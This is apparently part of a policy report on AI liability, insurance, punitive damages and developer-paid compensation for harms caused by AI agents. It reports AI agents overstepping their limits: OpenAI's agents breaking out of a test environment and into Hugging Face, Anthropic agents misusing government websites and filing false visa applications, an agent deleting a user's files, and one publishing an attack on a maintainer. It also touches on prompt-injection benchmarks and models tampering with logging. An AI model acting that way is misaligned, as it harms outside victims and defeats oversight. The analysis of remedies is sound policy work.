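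Weil would make developers buy liability insurance instead. An insurer also wants the developer's business, but it loses money if it underestimates the danger. The government would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. Weil's example is Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, which began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers worried about electricity.

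The argument is convincing for accidents that happen often enough to cost an insurer money. But an insurer that undercharges for rare catastrophes could make a profit every year for ten years, then fail when one happens. Weil relies on competition to keep prices accurate. Trout fears that competing insurers would underprice AI risk to win customers, and would prefer a single specialised insurer. Trout's view seems more plausible for catastrophes, because nothing corrects a price that is too low until the disaster happens.

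Weil also concedes that an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor when the loss is too large for it to pay. An insurer with a $2 billion limit loses the same amount in a $2 billion disaster as in a $2 trillion one. Weil would therefore make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. Weil would also keep government oversight of the most extreme risks, so the government would still need some of the expertise that the plan was meant to let it do without.

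Reti and Weil's bonds have a similar weakness, because their safety index would depend on outside assessors who don't lose money when they are wrong. The index would be more trustworthy if investors paid for it.

### Punitive damages after a near miss

For losses too large to insure, Weil proposes instead that courts award punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a catastrophe. The award would be large enough to make the developer bear the cost of that risk, even though the catastrophe never happened.

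The principle implies a fairly simple calculation. Let *H* be the harm from the catastrophe, *q* its probability and *A* the most that the developer could pay. Let *p* be the probability of a smaller accident that reveals the danger. The developer already expects to lose *qA*, so the part of the risk that it ignores is *q*(*H* − *A*). To make up for this, the punitive damages after each revealing accident should be

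*D* = *q*(*H* − *A*)/*p*

Suppose that releasing a model carries a one in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and that the developer could pay at most $50 billion. The developer ignores the other $950 billion of harm, which is an expected loss of $95 million. If the same fault has a one in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident that exposes it, the award should be $9.5 billion, on top of compensation for the accident. Releasing the model without fixing the fault then adds $95 million to the developer's expected costs, so it would do better to spend up to that amount on fixing it.

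The method fails if revealing accidents are too rare. If the chance of one were 1 in 1,000, the award would have to be $95 billion, which the developer could not pay. In this example, the chance must be at least about 1 in 500 for the method to work.

A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not occur. If it put the probability of the catastrophe at one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the award would fall to about $950 million. Experts could easily disagree by that much. The break-in at Hugging Face is an obvious candidate for such an award, and Weil argues that it involved the same failures as the gravest scenarios would, namely weakened safeguards and breached containment. But nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely it was to lead to something worse.

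American law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. If an accident caused $1 million of harm, a court could hardly award $9.5 billion in punitive damages. Legislators might achieve the same result with a civil penalty, but they would have to decide how to calculate it. Any award or penalty this large would also give a developer a strong reason to hide a near miss, so the rule would need strict reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers.

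### Can insurers price a disaster that has never happened?

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and there have been none for an AI catastrophe. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites before any had failed and reactors before any had melted down. They need only a price at which they are willing to sell coverage, and they can charge more when a developer's systems are hard to evaluate. That surcharge would give developers a reason to let outsiders test their models.

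Trout gives a more specific example from nuclear power. By the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while the latest government report estimated once in 20,000 years. The insurers were roughly right. This shows that people with money at stake can make good estimates from very little data, though it helped that reactors changed slowly and engineers understood how they could fail.

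Trout also cites cyber insurance, where the NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet claims took only 32.4 per cent of that year's premiums. But NotPetya did about $10 billion of damage worldwide, so insurers paid for less than a third of it. The faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 cost tens of billions of dollars, and insurers paid at most about $1.5 billion. Cyber insurers may have stayed profitable by leaving most of the losses with their customers, an outcome that compulsory catastrophe insurance is meant to prevent.

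Insurers do worst with disasters they have not imagined, such as the September 11 attacks and the Covid-19 lockdowns. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes an American exercise that could help. Each year the Treasury publishes a detailed scenario of a terrorist attack, which may include attacks on data centres, and asks insurers to estimate what it would cost them. A similar exercise for AI would cost little and could begin before any law required insurance, though it would not show how likely each scenario was.

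### Would rivals collude?

A mutual would bring the leading developers together to discuss safety, prices and each other's incidents. They could use the mutual to agree to adopt precautions slowly and cheaply, or to keep out new competitors. Trout answers that a 1945 law, the McCarran-Ferguson Act, already shields insurers from much of federal antitrust law but does not permit boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily turn a company away. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements between developers would probably survive an antitrust challenge, but would add an explicit exemption to the law to remove doubt.

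These answers deal with the legal risk to developers better than with the risk to the public. The more serious problem, which Trout describes, is that a single insurer for the whole industry might keep safety standards low. Under negligence, courts often judge a company by what the rest of its industry does, so higher standards would make the insurer's members easier to sue. Strict liability removes this motive, because the members would pay for the harm whatever the usual practice was. If a government allows a mutual, it should probably adopt strict liability for the catastrophes that the mutual covers, and give outsiders some say over its safety standards.

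### Bailouts and small companies

Developers may also expect the government to rescue them or compensate their victims. This is reasonable, because no government could ignore millions of people without electricity or medical care. But the expectation gives developers less reason to buy insurance. It also gives them less reason to take care, as insurance itself can.

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes making the government's role official. Developers would have to buy private insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring smaller losses, and federal reinsurance would cover extreme ones. Weil mentions a similar arrangement for terrorism, which limits total payouts to $100 billion a year, and notes that Congress could choose a higher limit for AI. Victims would benefit, but developers would have no financial reason to prevent the losses that federal reinsurance covered unless they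 paid for that reinsurance.

Trout (2024) proposed that developers above a certain level of computing power pay the government a fee for each training run, and that the government cover disasters that private insurers could not. The fee would depend on how much computing power the run used. This is close to a flat levy, though it might discourage some very large runs.

Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, think that a tax on AI risk is impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance. They prefer liability, which adjusts to the harm that happens. But the punitive damages Weil proposes would require a court to estimate the same risk after a near miss. The court would have the advantage of knowing more by then, though a tax would be collected before anything goes wrong.

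A high insurance requirement could also drive small developers out of business. Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models, had annualised revenue of about $100 million in May 2025, less than the estimated premium for a $2 billion policy. Trout would apply the mandate only to the largest developers, or increase the required cover with a company's activity. Trout also argues that banning captives helps smaller companies. If Google and Microsoft could insure themselves, there might be no insurer for anyone else. A mutual that needed their premiums would have to admit their competitors too.

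Weil is less sympathetic, and thinks the system is working if a company cannot afford the premium for what it does. That is right when the premium reflects the danger, but in a new market much of it would reflect the insurer's uncertainty, and a small company has less money to spend on proving that it is safe.

### When nobody could pay

All of these designs depend on courts, banks and victims still existing after the disaster. Some AI researchers fear that AI could cause human extinction, which would leave no one to compensate. Trout noted in 2024 that governments are also judgment-proof against such a risk, meaning that no one could collect damages from them.

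A payment can still influence a developer if it comes before the disaster. Trout argues that premiums for an uninsurable risk would work as a tax on dangerous activity, and that the government could spend the money on safety. Punitive damages after a near miss would also charge the developer before a catastrophe. Both approaches require someone to price a loss that can't be sensibly priced, and a small error in the estimated probability changes the bill by billions.

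Weil's other reply is that many precautions reduce both small and large risks. Developers that secure their models against theft, contain them during tests and monitor their agents will have fewer ordinary accidents, and probably a lower chance of an extreme one. This seems right for agents that break out of a test environment, because they are likely to do so in minor ways first. It is less reassuring for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because that model might cause no insured loss before the attack, so its developer's premium would give no warning.

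## What happens when developers pay for repairs themselves?

When anyone has paid for harm caused by AI, it has usually been an AI company. The value of these payments to the victim can vary widely. Suppose the companies behind the clinic's appointment agent want to make amends for the deleted records. They could refund the clinic's $1,500 subscription, send engineers to recover the records, or pay for its $100,000 loss. They could also help the wider sector, for example by funding better backups at small clinics. Or they could have deposited money in advance and promised it to any customer whose records the agent deleted without permission.

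A refund depends on the price of the service, so a victim who bought a cheap agent gets little. Money for a whole sector may prevent more harm than repairing one clinic's records would, but the clinic might never receive any of it. Direct help can cover the whole loss, but the victim usually has to wait for the company to offer it. Of these, the clinic could check only the deposit before giving the agent access to its records.

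### What Hugging Face asked for

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, made two public requests instead of suing. He asked OpenAI to release full records of the agents' actions to researchers and to provide "$100 million worth of computing power", which Hugging Face's community would use to build cyberdefences. The second request was for sector funding rather than damages, although The Next Web titled its article *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Delangue did not present the sum as Hugging Face's loss, and the computing power would have supported a wide group of developers.

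Delangue called the break-in the first cyberattack by autonomous agents, and therefore a problem for the whole industry. According to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026), some security researchers instead blamed human error, because OpenAI had apparently failed to isolate its test environment properly. The Next Web considers Delangue's account the more expensive one for OpenAI. In court, the human-error account might be more expensive, because a badly configured test is the kind of carelessness that Hugging Face would have to prove in a negligence suit.

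By the end of July, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request. The Next Web suggests two reasons. Full records would show competitors how OpenAI's models behave with their safeguards turned down, and a payment would set a price for a kind of accident that is likely to happen again. For everyone else, the second reason is an argument for paying, because a company that expects to pay $100 million for each break-in has a reason to budget for prevention.

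OpenAI did investigate, and it described the attack at a security conference in August. METR and Redwood Research reviewed some of the agents' transcripts, but Delangue wanted a much broader public release. Forlini (2026) reports in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that OpenAI had by then used 3 million hours of processor time and searched more than 7 billion log entries. The outside experts' estimates range from $4 million to $15 million because they are unsure which chips OpenAI used, and Forlini considers $7 million a safe estimate.

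OpenAI may have taken this computing time from its research budget rather than spending extra money. That would still be a loss, because it delays research. The investigation helped some victims by finding them, but it did not pay for their clean-up. Forlini points to OpenAI's own motives for the work, since hacking by a person would be a felony and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

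### The $1 billion pledge

On 3 September OpenAI promised ten times as much as Delangue had requested, but for different recipients. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes $1 billion of subsidised access to Daybreak, the company's cybersecurity models and products, along with training, technical support and partnerships. OpenAI wants recipients to use it all within six months. Priority goes to water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits, volunteers who maintain open-source software, and others with little money for security. The scheme began in the United States, and OpenAI said it would expand the scheme to partner countries.

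Recipients get the $1 billion as credit for OpenAI's own products, not as cash, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes. Applicants have no right to the credit, because the form in OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that applying does not guarantee eligibility, funding or access.

Credits also cost OpenAI less than their face value. Forlini cites a report from December 2025 that OpenAI sold computing at a 70 per cent margin. If Daybreak has the same margin, $1 billion of credits would cost the company about $300 million to honour, and unused credits would cost it nothing. The cost could be higher if OpenAI is short of chips and has to turn away paying customers. Some recipients may also become customers when their credits run out. A week after the pledge, OpenAI offered every verified American government body one version of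 Daybreak at half price.

The offer could still do a lot of good, for example by helping a small water company that can't afford a security team find and fix a flaw before criminals use it. OpenAI had already offered states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits and help after attacks on American water systems. OpenAI says they used the support to develop and check fixes while the water kept running.

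The pledge is, however, weak compensation for the July break-in. OpenAI did not mention Hugging Face or the incident in its announcement, and it reserved nothing for the organisations its agents had attacked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions the break-in only as background. Two of the agents' other targets, the Wikimedia Foundation (a nonprofit) and RubyGems (an open-source project), appear to belong to groups that can apply, but they would have to compete with other applicants. It is unclear whether any victim has received credits.

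The timing suggests that reputation mattered. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*, OpenAI announced the pledge on the day it released GPT-6 Astra, a model it classifies as "Critical" for its hacking ability. A company releasing such a model has good reason to be seen helping the defenders. It may also sincerely want to help them, and the water company benefits whatever the motive.

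### The White House's instruction

The American government has tried to make developers' help for victims less voluntary. On 9 October 2026, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, responded to Anthropic's disclosure that its agents had misused government websites. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed their full statement. In it, they told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". They told Anthropic in particular to provide "remediation services to the affected entities and any harmed Americans", and called the process "not optional".

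They did not cite a law that requires any of this, or name a penalty for refusing. They referred to an agreement with the leading developers, but it consists of voluntary commitments that six companies signed in September, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. President Trump has called it "morally binding". The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The instruction therefore seems to be a forceful request. It may still influence developers because, as Kahn notes, the administration's earlier requests came with an implied threat to restrict the release of new models.

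There is little evidence yet on compliance with the statement. Anthropic had told the State Department about twenty false visa applications the day before the statement, so that disclosure was not a response to it. Neither the applications nor the false murder tip had done any real damage, so there was also hardly anything to repair. An incident that cost a victim a lot of money would be a real test, because the statement does not explain who would measure the loss or what would happen if the developer offered too little.

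Federal agencies have since given more detail on reporting than on repair. The day after the task force's meeting, three of them published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Under these practices, developers should preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. This applies even when no outsider was affected. There are also channels for reporting near misses.

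Those records could help a victim more than a vague promise of repair, because they would show what the agent did. Hoefer points out that this also makes companies wary of writing them. A candid report on what engineers knew, and when, would help someone suing the company.

In November the task force urged federal agencies to limit, for twelve months, the regulatory liability of companies that report serious incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on the software company's news page. If so, the government moved within weeks from threatening developers to offering them protection. That may lead to more reports. Victims could still sue if the protection covers only action by regulators, but developers would be under less pressure to pay them without a lawsuit.

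### Spending settlements on the public

A government that wins money from a technology company can spend it on a sector, and does not have to accept the company's products instead of cash. *Settlement Wins Against Big Tech Should Underwrite Digital Resilience Funds* (2026), by the policy research group Federation of American Scientists, proposes that state attorneys general and courts direct such money to consumer education, independent research, and staff and tools for investigators. The proposal covers harm from social media and chatbots as well as other AI.

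Its main example is Facebook, which agreed in 2019 to pay the Federal Trade Commission $5 billion over privacy violations. Facebook's share price rose after the announcement, and within a few years the commission wanted to reopen the case over further alleged violations. The Federation concludes that the largest companies can absorb even record penalties, and that money paid into a general treasury does little to help the public defend itself.

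The second point is a good reason to spend the money differently, but doing so does not solve the first. A $5 billion penalty costs Facebook $5 billion whether the government spends it on digital literacy or on roads. Money for investigators and researchers is an exception, because if they detect more violations, companies will expect to pay more often and will have more reason to take precautions. A settlement of California's suit against OpenAI could, for example, pay independent experts to examine developers' logs.

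Education is less promising for harm from agents. It might persuade our clinic to keep a backup that the agent cannot reach. But nothing the imaging centre could have learned would have saved its forty scans, because it never used the agent. Companies might also like education programmes for the wrong reason, since these treat users' carelessness as the problem.

The money can go to victims or to work that benefits the public. Victims with large, provable losses should come first. But when each person's share would be tiny, as with the 21 cents that every Equifax victim would have received from the cash fund, a research programme is probably a better use of the money. A fund also needs firm rules on spending. American states used most of their money from the 1998 tobacco settlement for purposes other than preventing smoking.

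### Verifiable agent insurance

In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University describe a form of developer-paid repair that does not depend on goodwill. The company providing an agent would deposit money and promise to pay users if the agent breaks a specific rule. No insurer takes on the risk and the provider pays every claim itself, so despite the name, the scheme is closer to a tenant's deposit held by a third party than to insurance.

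The paper's example is an email assistant that may write only to people on an approved list. The provider turns this promise into a rule that a computer can check. To prevent itself from secretly weakening the promise later, the provider registers digital fingerprints of the rule and the list on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can alter. It then puts 1 ether, a digital currency, into escrow, where a program on the blockchain holds the money and releases it only under set conditions. The program pays 0.1 ether for each broken promise, so the deposit covers ten claims.

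Suppose the assistant sends a confidential invoice to Bob, who is not on the list. The software around the assistant records the action, the recipient and the result, and gives the user a signed fingerprint of the record. The user files a challenge with the latest fingerprint and posts a bond, which deters baseless claims. The escrow program sets aside 0.1 ether. The provider has three days to send the full record to an independent verifier, which checks it against the fingerprints and applies the rule. Because Bob is not on the list, the user automatically receives the 0.1 ether and gets the bond back. If the assistant had written only to Alice, the provider would have kept the bond.

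Nobody has to argue about negligence or the value of the loss. Keeping the records costs less than a cent per session, and the verifier takes about a third of a second to assess a record of 10,000 actions. The vaccine programme's overheads are far higher, but it has to decide much harder questions.

The researchers tested the system on three standard benchmarks for agents. They compared its verdicts with the benchmarks' own records of successful attacks, or with labels chosen by a majority vote of three language models. Human reviewers agreed with those labels in 51 of 60 sampled runs. The first attempt used the records the agents already produced. For the second, the researchers changed the software in two of the benchmarks to record permissions and other details in a form a computer could check.

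| Test | Runs that broke a rule | Detected with existing records | Detected with better records | False alarms with better records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (attackers plant malicious instructions) | 427 | 93.4% | Not retested | 16 of 194 |
| τ³-bench (customer service) | 274 | 17.9% | 59.9% | 1 of 53 |
| ClawsBench (office work) | 8 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 5 of 51 |
| All | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% | 22 of 298 |

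The overall detection rates depend heavily on AgentDojo, which supplied 60 per cent of the rule-breaking runs. Our clinic's appointment agent works more like the customer service agents, so their rise in detection from about 18 to 60 per cent is probably a better guide for us. Most of that improvement came from recording what the user had authorised.

The system wrongly reported a violation in 6.7 per cent of the compliant runs with existing records, and in 7.4 per cent with better records. In one case, a user gave an agent his wife's address and asked it to email her hotel details. The system reported a violation when the agent did so, because her address was not on the formal list. Such mistakes could become expensive if real violations are rare. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 100 of 10,000 sessions. With better records, the system would detect about 80 of those violations and raise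 about 730 false alarms. Users don't have to show a loss to claim, so many of those who received a false alarm would have a reason to file.

### What the system cannot judge

The verifier can apply only rules that require no interpretation. It could have checked a promise that Replit's agent would not delete a database without approval, if Replit had recorded both the deletion and the lack of approval. It could not decide whether an agent had defamed someone, a question that arose in February 2026 when an agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

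The system can also check only what the agent's tools record. In July 2026 an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted nearly all the files on a user's computer with a general-purpose command. The system could have checked whether the user had approved that command, but not which files it would delete. The system also depends on the provider installing the recording software properly and on the agent being unable to tamper with that software. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that the most capable models may be able to tamper with it.

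The system's largest omission is outside victims. Only someone registered for a session can file a claim about it, so neither the imaging centre nor Hugging Face could have used the system.

Even a registered customer might not recover its loss, because the payout is fixed in advance. The researchers have not worked out how large it should be. If the clinic loses $100,000 and the payout is $500, the clinic gets the $500 quickly but has to seek the rest elsewhere. If the payout is very large, users might trick the agent into breaking its promise to collect the money. The researchers would pay even then, because they think an agent should follow its rules whatever anyone tells it. Each session can yield only one payout per promise, which limits how much these users can collect.

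The paper also describes a rival system called Recourse, in which providers specify in advance how they will repair the damage. That would suit the clinic better, since it wants its records back. But someone has to design a repair for each tool the agent uses, and Recourse's developers have tested it only with artificial failures.

### When does paying make a developer more careful?

The developer in the earlier example could spend $400,000 a year on a check that prevents six deletions, each of which costs a customer $100,000. If it plans to donate $1 million to cybersecurity whatever happens, installing the check would not reduce the donation, so the donation gives the developer no financial reason to install it.

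Now suppose the developer has promised $100,000 for every unauthorised deletion, and every affected customer files a claim. If the verifier detects 63.6 per cent of the deletions, the check saves the developer about $382,000 a year in payouts, which is slightly less than it costs. At 79.8 per cent it saves about $479,000, and the developer should install it. Better records can therefore make the developer more careful without any change in the promised amount. (This ignores false alarms, which would cost about the same with or without the check.)

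A voluntary gift could have a similar effect if companies expected to have to make one after every serious incident. If a break-in always led to a pledge that cost $300 million, a developer that cut its yearly risk of a break-in from 10 to 5 per cent would save an average of $15 million a year. But OpenAI did not link its pledge to the break-in, so other developers have little reason to expect a similar cost. A gift may also weaken deterrence if it makes regulators or the public more forgiving. Companies that offered free credit monitoring after data breaches faced fewer lawsuits, although the offer may not have been the cause.

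BP's $20 billion trust shows that a payment arranged after the harm can be large and binding. But BP agreed to it under heavy pressure from a president, and it already faced enormous legal liability. Few developers will face that much pressure over a clinic's records.

A promise made beforehand has a different weakness. The provider chooses what to promise, so it can leave out rules that its agent often breaks and deposit very little. If the email assistant's provider has 1 ether in escrow and eleven users have valid claims, the eleventh waits until someone adds money, and the design doesn't force the provider to add any. Paying everyone in full for the faulty update that cost 10,000 businesses $600 million would take a $600 million deposit. An insurer would need much less capital to cover unrelated accidents, though a faulty update that affected many customers at once would strain it too.

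Large customers could correct some of this by refusing to buy an agent without a serious promise and an adequate deposit. The researchers think providers would take part to show that their agents can be trusted, possibly as a step towards a sale. A small clinic has less bargaining power but could benefit from the same terms if the provider offered them to everyone. The imaging centre can't demand anything because it buys nothing from the provider, so a deposit would protect it only if the law required one and let outsiders claim. That would be very close to compulsory insurance, with the provider as its own insurer.
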